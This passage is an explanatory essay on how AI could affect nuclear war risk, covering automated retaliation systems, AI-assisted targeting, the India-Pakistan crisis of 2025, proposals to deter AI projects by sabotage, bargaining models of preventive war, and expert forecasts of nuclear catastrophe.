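AI can mislead officials even when they keep the final decision, though a common objection is that human control makes these risks minor. The officials who prepared to stop the Chinese ship were in control, but they were acting on a chatbot's mistake. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon, which is probably right about an AI system launching missiles by itself. Researchers have not yet tested whether experienced officials who receive AI advice in a realistic nuclear crisis become more likely to escalate, so the size of this effect is largely guesswork.

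### Communications and automatic retaliation

Leaders need working communications to order retaliation, hold back their own forces and talk to the enemy. AI could help hackers find a way into these systems, but it could also help defend them. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is already working on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control.

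Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues studied this danger in 2023 using wargames, with military officers, officials and academics as players. Many players who could hack the enemy's nuclear command system did so, even though a state that expects to lose its communications has a reason to fire while it still can. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could hack the system also launched a nuclear attack.

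During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to allow retaliation even if an attack cut off its leaders. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Such a system could make a crisis safer, because leaders who know that retaliation will happen without them have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But a sensor error combined with a communications failure could give a junior officer the power to start a nuclear war.

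A state might also automate its weapons to threaten others. A threat to attack a country that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but that would not stop a computer. The strategy resembles a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, so that only the other can avoid a crash.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 800 members of the British public in September 2023. The participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. The first version did not mention nuclear weapons. The participants then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened a nuclear attack. Half were told that President Putin would make the final decision, and half that a computer would.

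With the vague warning, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. With an explicit threat, 56% did, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. The effect was larger when the computer would decide instead of Putin. Participants then put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average, and the share strongly opposed to defying the threat was 20%, up from 10.9%.

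A second study, with about 1,060 people, left out the blunt statement that a computer would make the final decision. A third study gave similar scenarios to 117 members of the British parliament. Both found some evidence that automation makes a threat more credible or effective, but the results were somewhat inconsistent. Members of the public, unlike the politicians, thought automated threats were more likely to lead to an accident.

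The participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the first study, also that the automatic system was on. A real government would have trouble proving this, since its rivals couldn't inspect the software and might suspect a hidden off switch. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) still treats the temptation to use such a system as serious. If two rivals both used one, neither could back down after a false alarm.

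### The pace of targeting in the Iran war

A nuclear crisis could also grow out of a conventional war in which AI helps choose the targets. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), a Palantir system called Maven helped American forces hit over 1,000 targets in one day, or about one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams sharing that work around the clock would each have had about 29 minutes per target.

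One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. US officials quoted in the press blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a person makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had any part in the strike.

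The school may have been on a target list long before any AI system processed it, so AI may not have made the mistake. But fast targeting leaves people less time to notice outdated information. If only 1% of targets were wrong, a campaign of this size would hit ten wrong targets a day. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, some of them might be command posts, radars or launchers that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. AI could help by checking every target against a list of nuclear sites, but the list would have to be correct, and states have good reasons to keep their nuclear sites secret.

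### Missiles near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters

India and Pakistan came close to this kind of mistake in May 2025. Their four-day conflict began when India struck what it called militant sites in Pakistan, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. On 10 May, Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan airbase, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the authority that controls the arsenal, but the defence minister then denied that one was planned. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

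Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. AI could identify the type of missile and predict its target in that time, but it couldn't determine what kind of warhead was inside. Pakistan could have waited for the missile to land, because one explosion would not have destroyed its ability to retaliate. It probably could not have launched a nuclear missile in 45 seconds anyway, since SIPRI counts none of its warheads as deployed.

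False information made the situation worse. Rumours spread online that India had hit a nuclear storage site, which the Indian air force denied. A faked video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Matt Korda warned afterwards that strikes on nuclear-related sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, could have turned the conflict into a nuclear crisis. AI makes such videos easier to make. Software can help expose them, but perhaps not before a frightened government has reacted.

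There is no good evidence that AI caused the dangerous moments in this conflict. Two rivals with fast missiles and nuclear sites near ordinary bases can end up in a dangerous crisis without AI. AI would add to the danger if it let both sides hit many more targets before their leaders could talk.

### AI in nuclear command today

Governments reveal little about how they use AI in their nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp believe that nuclear uses of AI are clearly a lower priority for the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sounds more alarmed. Its paper *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise and its supporting systems, including intelligence, targeting and cyber operations.

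These accounts are compatible, because a military can keep AI out of the launch system and still use it to produce the intelligence a president reads before deciding whether to launch. How much AI contributes to that intelligence is probably a better guide to the risk than whether the official command system uses any AI.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China made the commitment jointly with the United States in November 2024, when President Xi met President Biden. Chatham House suggests extending that joint commitment to all nuclear states, or asking each to make its own statement if they can't agree on a joint one.

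On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear states boycotted the meeting (Lederer 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

The promises are useful because they discourage the most reckless designs, but they cover only the last step. A president with two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would still formally be in control, as would the officer in the Dead Hand bunker. The promises don't set a minimum time for decisions or require a second source that doesn't depend on the same AI. They also give other countries no way to check what the software does, so a state could break its promise with an update that no satellite would detect.

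The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that every nuclear state carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch. In the past, reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it properly. Both assumptions may be wrong for AI systems, most of which commercial companies develop outside direct government control.

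Reviewers could first trace which warnings and intelligence reports depend on AI. They could then feed false alarms into an exercise and count how many the crews reject, with and without the AI's advice. They could also ask the system the same question repeatedly, as Jensen and colleagues did, and switch it off to see whether the staff can still do the work.

A state can review its own systems without waiting for a treaty or revealing secrets to its rivals. It would benefit even if no other country did the same, because no state wants to start a nuclear war by mistake. But secrecy would limit who could take part in the review, and the government might ignore the results.

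## Could fast and uneven economic growth lead to war?

Growth changes the balance of power only if some states grow faster than others. If two equal economies both grew by 30% a year, each would be almost 14 times as large after ten years, and they would still be equal. If one grew by 30% a year and the other by 3%, the first would be about three times the size of the second after five years and about ten times its size after ten years. The slower state would still be richer than before, but its rival could outspend it on weapons, research and allies.

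Shifts on this scale used to take generations. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Germany's economy went from about 70% of the size of Britain's in 1870 to slightly larger in 1913. If one country grew 30% a year and another grew 3%, the same relative change would take about 20 months. Forecasts of such fast growth may well be wrong, but even at 10% against 3%, it would take only about six years.

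### Why a declining state might fight now

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. They may have secret information about their strength or resolve and a motive to bluff about it. Or they may not trust each other to keep a deal, because no authority above them can enforce it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

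A rising state cannot credibly promise that it will not exploit its future strength, even if both it and the declining state want such a promise. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may fight while it still can because, in Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept later. It may do this even if it doesn't expect an attack or think its rival is hostile.

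A simple example has two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. The declining state's chance of winning a war is *p1* in the first period and *p2* in the second. War costs the declining state *cA* and the rising state *cB*. If the declining state fights in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both periods, so the declining state's expected payoff is 2*p1* − *cA*.

If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rising state would rather fight than hand over more than *p2* + *cB*. War is therefore unavoidable if:

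2*p1* − *cA* > 1 + *p2* + *cB*

| Situation | *p1* | *p2* | Cost to each side | Fighting now | Best peaceful offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large decline, cheap war | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Small decline, cheap war | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Large decline, secure nuclear retaliation | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.2 | 2 |

War is unavoidable only in the first case. In the last case, the formula gives 3.2 for the peaceful offer, but the most a state could receive over two periods is 2. The prospect of nuclear retaliation prevents war in that case because it makes war worse than any settlement, even though the declining state would probably "win" the war.

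Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extends the argument to many periods. He assumes that war permanently destroys a share *d* of the prize. If both states care enough about the future, war becomes unavoidable when the rising state's chance of winning increases by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) between one round of bargaining and the next:

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Shift that makes war unavoidable |
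|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 33% | More than 50 points |
| 50% or more | No shift is large enough |

A slow decline is less dangerous than a sudden one because it leaves time for many small concessions. In this model, if a war would destroy 10% of the prize, a sudden 70-point shift in power makes war unavoidable, but ten 7-point shifts do not. So fast growth is dangerous if power shifts faster than diplomats can renegotiate.

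The theory has some historical support. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise. Fearon still doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, since German leaders at first hoped that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war.

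Ordinary economic growth may have been too slow to cause the sudden shifts in power that can lead to war. In a paper discussed on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programmes, such as an attempt to build nuclear weapons. If rivals can see such a programme, their threat of a preventive attack may deter it. If they can't, they may attack on weak evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. With AI, economic growth might shift power as fast as a military build-up does, and much of the important work could happen in secret.

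### When a state expects to lose its deterrent

Suppose war would cost each side 2 today, but the declining state expects its rival to be able to disarm it in the second period. This would be technically hard to achieve (see earlier sections), but the expectation alone can change behaviour. The rival's cost of war would then fall from 2 to 0.1, and the best peaceful offer would fall from 2 to 1.3. The declining state still wouldn't deliberately start a nuclear war, because its rival can retaliate today, so fighting now would bring it −0.2.

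It would, however, accept a considerable risk of war to stop the shift. If it could sabotage the rival's programme and keep 0.9 of the prize in both periods, it would get 1.8. If sabotage had a 25% chance of causing a nuclear war, its average result would be 0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × (−0.2) = 1.3, the same as the best peaceful offer. At any lower risk, it would do better by sabotaging. This invented example shows how the expected loss of a deterrent could cause a war that neither side would choose.

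The leading state might also have a reason to attack. If it can disarm its rival today but expects the rival to build better submarines, its own power is about to decline. Its position could resemble the first row of the table, with a 90% chance of success now, a 20% chance later and a low cost of war. But a real leader would have to believe those figures, which no test could confirm. Sam Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an attack, and they didn't want to start another war.

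Secrecy increases the risk of war through Fearon's other mechanism. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Russia refused to compromise partly because it thought Japan would not dare to attack, and Japan could not correct this mistake without revealing its plans. A state that used AI to track a rival's submarines would face the same problem, because proving that it could find them would help the rival hide them again. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both mechanisms, but especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

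### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states should threaten to sabotage one another's attempts to dominate the world through AI, in order to deter them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. MAIM would stop a project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack.

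Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mainly want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. They argue that such projects are easy to disrupt because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. They also want states to agree on which activities would provoke sabotage and to let others verify what they are doing.

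Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, argue that a state which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that early sabotage would show how far its rivals were willing to go. This is a reasonable argument that a project would be delayed, but a weaker one that the state would be deterred, because a government that thinks its survival depends on winning may accept the delay.

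Another difficulty is that rivals might not have time to respond. David Abecassis warns that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could get far enough ahead for response time to matter, because American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, states would have less reason to sabotage one another, but a government could still overestimate its rival's lead.

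*Against racing to AGI* describes MAIM as a temporary measure at best. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train powerful systems without huge, visible data centres. If companies also learn to keep out hackers and spies, missile strikes may be the only form of sabotage left. A missile aimed at a data centre in a nuclear state could easily start the war that MAIM was meant to prevent. The paper notes that an uncontrolled AI race also raises the risk of nuclear war, but it does not assess which danger is greater.

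MAIM also offers little to a state that can't sabotage its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their models. Russia could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it would have less reason to start such a war as long as it trusted its submarines and missiles.

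Fear of a shared disaster may not stop a race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players deciding when to deploy an AI system that might cause a global catastrophe. Both suffer the catastrophe no matter who deploys first, so making it larger doesn't give either player a reason to let the other go first. It also widens the range of conditions in which both rush to deploy even though they expect to lose on average.

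This result depends on Tan's assumption that the second player gets almost nothing because the winner can take away its sovereignty. A secure nuclear deterrent would weaken that assumption. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, which makes coming second less terrible. A deterrent that protects the loser's independence might have a similar effect, giving states less reason to race or to sabotage the leader.

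### Could a rich state coerce a nuclear one step by step?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a state with a huge economic lead could defeat a nuclear rival without attacking its arsenal, by demanding one concession at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war. In the essay's example, the United States pushes for Taiwan's independence, backed by overwhelming conventional forces and propaganda that persuades China's elite that they cannot win. Meanwhile, deniable cyberattacks could slow the rival's industry and research. The essay also suggests that if Russia fell far behind in AI, it might collapse as the Soviet Union did after an expensive arms race, without losing a war.

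Bargaining theory offers some support for the idea that sudden shifts in power can lead to war. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the weaker state keeps giving way and never fights, even though its losses add up. If each of ten demands took 7% of what it had left, it would keep slightly less than half. War comes when a single concession, such as giving up a vital mountain pass, would change the balance sharply. For a nuclear state, that might be a concession that exposed its submarines.

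According to the essay, nobody can reliably predict when a state will consider a demand worth a nuclear response. Leaders may react to a threat to their own rule, to domestic politics or to an insult. If each of ten demands carried an independent 2% chance of provoking nuclear use, the total risk would be about 18%. A very persuasive AI system might help the stronger state judge or influence the weaker state's reactions, but the weaker state could have AI advisers of its own.

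Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that wealth would translate into this much power. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear states depend less on which is stronger than on which cares more about the issue and will accept more risk. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have had little success forcing it to give up anything it considers vital. Despite its technology, the United States also failed to win in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where its enemies had no nuclear weapons.

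These examples are good evidence about demands that threaten a government's survival. They are weaker evidence about smaller demands over trade, distant allies or access to technology, where the richer state may care just as much as the poorer one. North Korea has kept its weapons and its government, but it is poor and isolated. A nuclear state left behind by an AI boom could similarly keep its territory but lose almost all its influence.

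Very fast AI progress could weaken the argument from resolve. Lalwani accepts that it "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, one state could gain a temporary and dangerous advantage, and its rival might not notice a breakthrough in analyzing intelligence already collected. He expects testing, military bureaucracy and leaders' caution to slow any attempt to exploit such an advantage, but says nobody can know for how long. He also accepts that new forms of pressure might get around nuclear weapons.

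### Does growth make war less likely?

There are good reasons to expect richer states to fight less. They usually trade more, so a war would cut them off from customers and suppliers. Much of their wealth comes from skills, companies and technology, which an invader would struggle to seize. They also have more to lose, and their people may be less willing to die for land.

Most of the statistical evidence concerns trade. *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (Oneal and Russett, 1997) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 1985 and found that those that depended more on trade with each other had fewer militarised disputes (threats or uses of force), after allowing for democracy, alliances and relative power. By contrast, *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996) found that close trading partners were more likely to have such disputes from 1870 to 1938.

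The direction of cause is also uncertain, since peace may lead states to trade. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny (2004), in *Trade Still Follows the Flag*, allowed for this and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not clearly reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* that trade does reduce conflict when the analysis accounts better for distance and country size. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while their trade with other countries makes it more likely because they depend less on each other.

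Wealth seems to have mixed effects on the risk of war. Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) found that development and open financial markets were associated with less conflict, especially between neighbours. But rich states can also afford to fight far from home. On relative growth, Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counts 16 cases in 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Critics dispute his choice of cases, and neither of the two that began after 1945 led to war, perhaps because of nuclear weapons.

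On balance, trade between two states probably makes war between them somewhat less likely. But the evidence is a poor guide to explosive growth. The fastest-growing large economies in these studies grew by roughly 10% a year, and most of the disputes were minor and did not involve two nuclear states. China grew at about that rate for three decades without fighting the United States, but it grew by selling goods to the rest of the world. A country whose robots could make nearly everything at home might trade much less and have less to lose from a war. It might also want more land, energy and minerals for its factories.

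Growth also makes the future more valuable, so a declining state expects to lose more as its power falls. Suppose the prize in the second period is worth 10 instead of 1, and war costs each side 0.1. If the declining state's chance of winning stays at 0.9, fighting now brings it 9.8 and the best peaceful offer is 10.1, so war is avoidable. If its chance falls to 0.2 by the second period, fighting now still brings 9.8, but the best peaceful offer is only 3.1. The state would then do better by fighting, even though under peace it would be richer in the second period than in the first.

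Even a cost of 2 each would not prevent war in this example, because fighting would bring 7.9 and the best offer is 5. The example probably overstates the risk of nuclear war, because such a war would also destroy much of the future growth. If the cost rose tenfold along with the prize, fighting would be far worse than any settlement. But a state that could rebuild quickly with robots might lose less. In a reply to a reader, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also raises the concern that leaders might take greater risks with their citizens' lives if they no longer needed them as workers or soldiers.

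### Reassuring a rival

A rising state has reason to limit or share its new strength, because this may save it from attack. Fearon mentions an old European practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Sharing access to AI could serve the same purpose.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that states could make such promises believable by adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips. The processor could report how a state used the chips or block forbidden uses. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same chip, which would shut down if their outputs differed.

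States could promise to preserve the balance of power by capping the computing power they use for AI, sharing their best models, giving one another a veto over new training runs or developing advanced AI in a joint project. The leading state would have to give up much of its advantage, so it would probably prefer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. Under this guarantee, it would keep developing AI but promise not to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

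A sovereignty guarantee is harder to verify. States could count each other's missile interceptors, mainly by satellite, as they could under the old treaty on missile defences, but nobody can list every future invention that might expose a submarine. Checking for such inventions could mean monitoring a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might become possible if AI systems on verified chips did most of the research, though they call the idea speculative. The chips would also need protection from tampering. If inspectors tested one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips, but a thief might need only one compromised chip to steal a powerful model.

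The commitment problem also affects the negotiations. The lagging state may be too weak to insist on the guarantee by the time a dangerous new technology appears, so it has a reason to demand limits early, while the leader has the least reason to accept them.

Physical limits would be more convincing than a promise about intentions. In the two-period example with a low cost of war, the best peaceful offer matches the value of fighting if the rising state's future cost of war is at least 0.5 instead of 0.1. The rising state could keep that cost high by building few interceptors and leaving its rival's submarines alone near their home ports. It could still change its mind, but a large missile defence takes years to build, which would give the rival time to respond. Lalwani also recommends easier steps that don't depend on a treaty, such as keeping lines of communication open and taking care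 when talking publicly about racing to build a "wonder weapon".

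## How large do experts and forecasters expect the effects to be?

Aird and Aldred rated 17 technological developments that might increase nuclear risk. By importance they meant how much a development would change the odds and consequences of nuclear war if it happened. Likelihood covered both whether it would happen and how soon. Steerability was how much influence altruistic outsiders could have over it. These are the ratings that bear most directly on AI and on the survival of nuclear forces:

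| Development | Importance | Likelihood | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted production and design of weapons | Medium/high | Medium/low | Medium |
| Better detection of nuclear forces | Medium/high | Medium/high | Medium/low |
| Missile defence | Medium | Medium | Medium/low |
| Advances in AI capabilities | Medium/high | Medium/high | Medium |
| More AI in nuclear command systems | Medium | Medium | Medium |

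Aird and Aldred rated only better detection, advances in AI and better cyber capabilities as medium/high for both importance and likelihood. They gave their one "high" for importance to atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects atom by atom, but they thought it unlikely.

They call the ratings quick, rough guesses. Aird did the first research in 2021 and then moved to other work. The two finished a rough version in 2022 and published it in 2023 without adjusting it for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They warn that it falls short of the usual standards of Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that supported Aird's work. Each rating covers a wide range. "Missile defence" could mean a few dozen interceptors in Alaska or 100,000 in orbit. The two were looking for ways technology could increase risk, so they mostly left out ways it could reduce it. The medium/low rating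 for the likelihood of AI-assisted design is the most likely to be out of date, because AI has become much better at engineering software since 2022.

### The King's College London survey

Favaro (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, asked 61 experts how ten technologies might affect a crisis between Britain and another nuclear state over the next ten years. Of these experts, 58% came from policy and the rest from science and technology. She found them through her own and her colleagues' contacts, and asked them to score only the technologies they knew well. Each expert scored 3.8 technologies on average, so an average of about 23 experts scored each technology.

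The impact score is the average of answers to five questions: whether the technology could help deliver a disarming first strike, whether it would erode nuclear command, how it would affect decision time, whether it would spread false information, and whether defences against it exist. The feasibility score is higher if Britain would face fewer financial, legal, technical and other barriers to using the technology. Both scores have a maximum of 5.

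| Technology | Impact | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that physically destroy satellites | 3.84 | 2.68 |
| Satellite jamming and spoofing | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| Hypersonic missiles | 3.73 | 3.30 |
| Deepfakes | 3.71 | 3.62 |
| AI-powered cyber operations | 3.69 | 3.05 |
| Satellites that approach other satellites | 3.58 | 3.29 |
| Robot swarms | 3.20 | 3.23 |
| Lasers and other directed-energy weapons | 2.83 | 3.41 |
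| AI for surveillance | 2.75 | 3.74 |
| Small surveillance satellites | 2.44 | 4.29 |

Favaro was most worried about deepfakes and about satellite jamming and spoofing (broadcasting false signals), because they scored high on both measures. The top five impact scores are within 0.15 points of one another and there were few respondents, so the exact order means little.

Favaro ranked AI for surveillance second from bottom, whereas Aird and Aldred put better detection near the top. Much of this difference probably comes from the scoring, because Favaro gave the five questions equal weight. A technology that made a disarming strike easier could still get a low score if it also gave leaders more time and better information. Favaro saw surveillance AI as a chance to make crises safer, which makes sense for a state watching for an attack but not for one whose submarines have become easier to find.

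### Forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe

Neither set of ratings gives a probability. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts, members of the American public, and "superforecasters" (people who had done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The last column below spreads each group's median estimate evenly over 21 years.

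| Group | Respondents | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

Other forecasts were in the same broad range. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 forecasting project, estimated a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would start that year. Its forecasters thought the yearly risk had been similar during the Cold War.

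Williams and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would change if certain events happened by 2030. The median expert would triple their forecast of the risk if fighting between Russia and the United States killed 500 people, and slightly more than double it if China invaded Taiwan. The median respondent would not change their forecast if missile submarines became more detectable, and those who did expect an effect disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk. This is surprising because deterrence depends so much on submarines. Respondents may have pictured gradual progress in detection, so their answers are weak evidence about the effect of a sudden breakthrough.

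The experts and superforecasters also estimated how much an agreement on AI in nuclear command would reduce the risk of catastrophe, which gives some idea of how much such AI worried them. Under the agreement, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would develop a joint way of assessing this AI and suspend the riskiest uses. The median expert expected the agreement to cut the risk by 20%, which implies that the risk is 25% higher without it. The median superforecaster expected a cut of only 7%. They answered in the summer of 2024, so their estimates don't reflect AI progress since then. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a related project, in which professional forecasters estimate whether confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command would succeed.

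### Would states respond recklessly or carefully?

Any estimate of AI's effect on nuclear risk depends on how governments react to AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that most predictions of instability assume governments will react badly to uncertainty. A state that expects to lose a fast war within hours might automate its early warning or let local commanders launch on their own authority. But uncertainty could also make a state more careful. Armed forces test their weapons heavily because they want them to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. If AI detected a launch sooner, leaders would also have more time to think.

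Horowitz thinks both sides could be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first. After accidents and disappointments they trust it too little, even though it has improved, and their trust comes to match its performance only with experience. The first stage is the most dangerous, because officers may believe a false warning. In the second, they might ignore a good system that had correctly identified a false alarm. Participants in workshops that the RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn described in 2018 also expected the greatest danger just after AI made something new possible, and thought that mature systems might eventually make fewer mistakes than people.

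He also expects states that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI. North Korea and Pakistan, which may feel more vulnerable, could find automation more tempting than the United States does. If he is right, better sensors could make AI in command systems more dangerous, because a state that feared losing its missiles would be more willing to automate its response.

Horowitz accepts that there is almost no direct evidence on any of this. Armed forces have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems, so he finds it hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one". His more hopeful argument also relies on assumptions. In one of his own examples, crews of the American Patriot air defence system fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 after trusting a mistaken identification. Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, so people can trust a system too much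 long after it stops being new.

### Why the numbers are hard to use

Forecasters usually improve by checking their predictions against events, but there has been no nuclear war since 1945 to check against. If the yearly risk had been 0.1% since then, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would have been 92%. At 0.5% a year it would have been 67%, and at 1% a year 44%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore only weak evidence against the higher figures. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 security experts, whose median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20%. No attack happened, but that would be the result four times out of five if the estimate was right.

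Without feedback, even good forecasters can disagree wildly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) mentions eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London over the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. In three workshops, Carnegie asked 36 experts and forecasters how hypothetical crises set in 2029 might escalate. It found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty", which it attributes mostly to real disagreement about how escalation works. Participants disagreed about the most likely path to nuclear use and about how much the original crisis would matter later.

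Officials act on such numbers anyway. Carnegie cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that in autumn 2022 American intelligence estimated a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The United States apparently responded with a diplomatic campaign to warn Russia of the consequences.

Adding up separate estimates for each technology would also be a mistake. Williams and colleagues asked about six policies separately and then together. The median expert's separate estimates add up to a 94% reduction in risk, but the median expert expected only a 50% reduction from the whole package. Two policies may prevent the same war, and adding their effects would count that war twice. The superforecasters' separate estimates add up to 43%, and they gave 42% for the package, so they saw less overlap. Technologies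 can overlap in the same way. A war might require both a faulty AI warning and a leader who already feared losing his submarines. Technologies can also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, as when a first strike leaves so few missiles that a mediocre defence can stop most of them.

Few people know both AI and nuclear forces well. The experts Williams and colleagues surveyed came mostly from universities and think tanks, and their most common field of study was international relations. Very few were from eastern Europe or East Asia, so their answers reflect little first-hand knowledge of Russia, China or North Korea.

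AI specialists have trouble forecasting their own field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Any forecast of how AI will affect nuclear risk has to rely on guesses that differ this much.

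### What a doubled risk would add

Although the estimates are so uncertain, a simple calculation shows what a change in yearly risk would mean over time. As Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out, the cumulative risk keeps growing even if the yearly risk stays low. If the risk of nuclear war is *r* each year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is:

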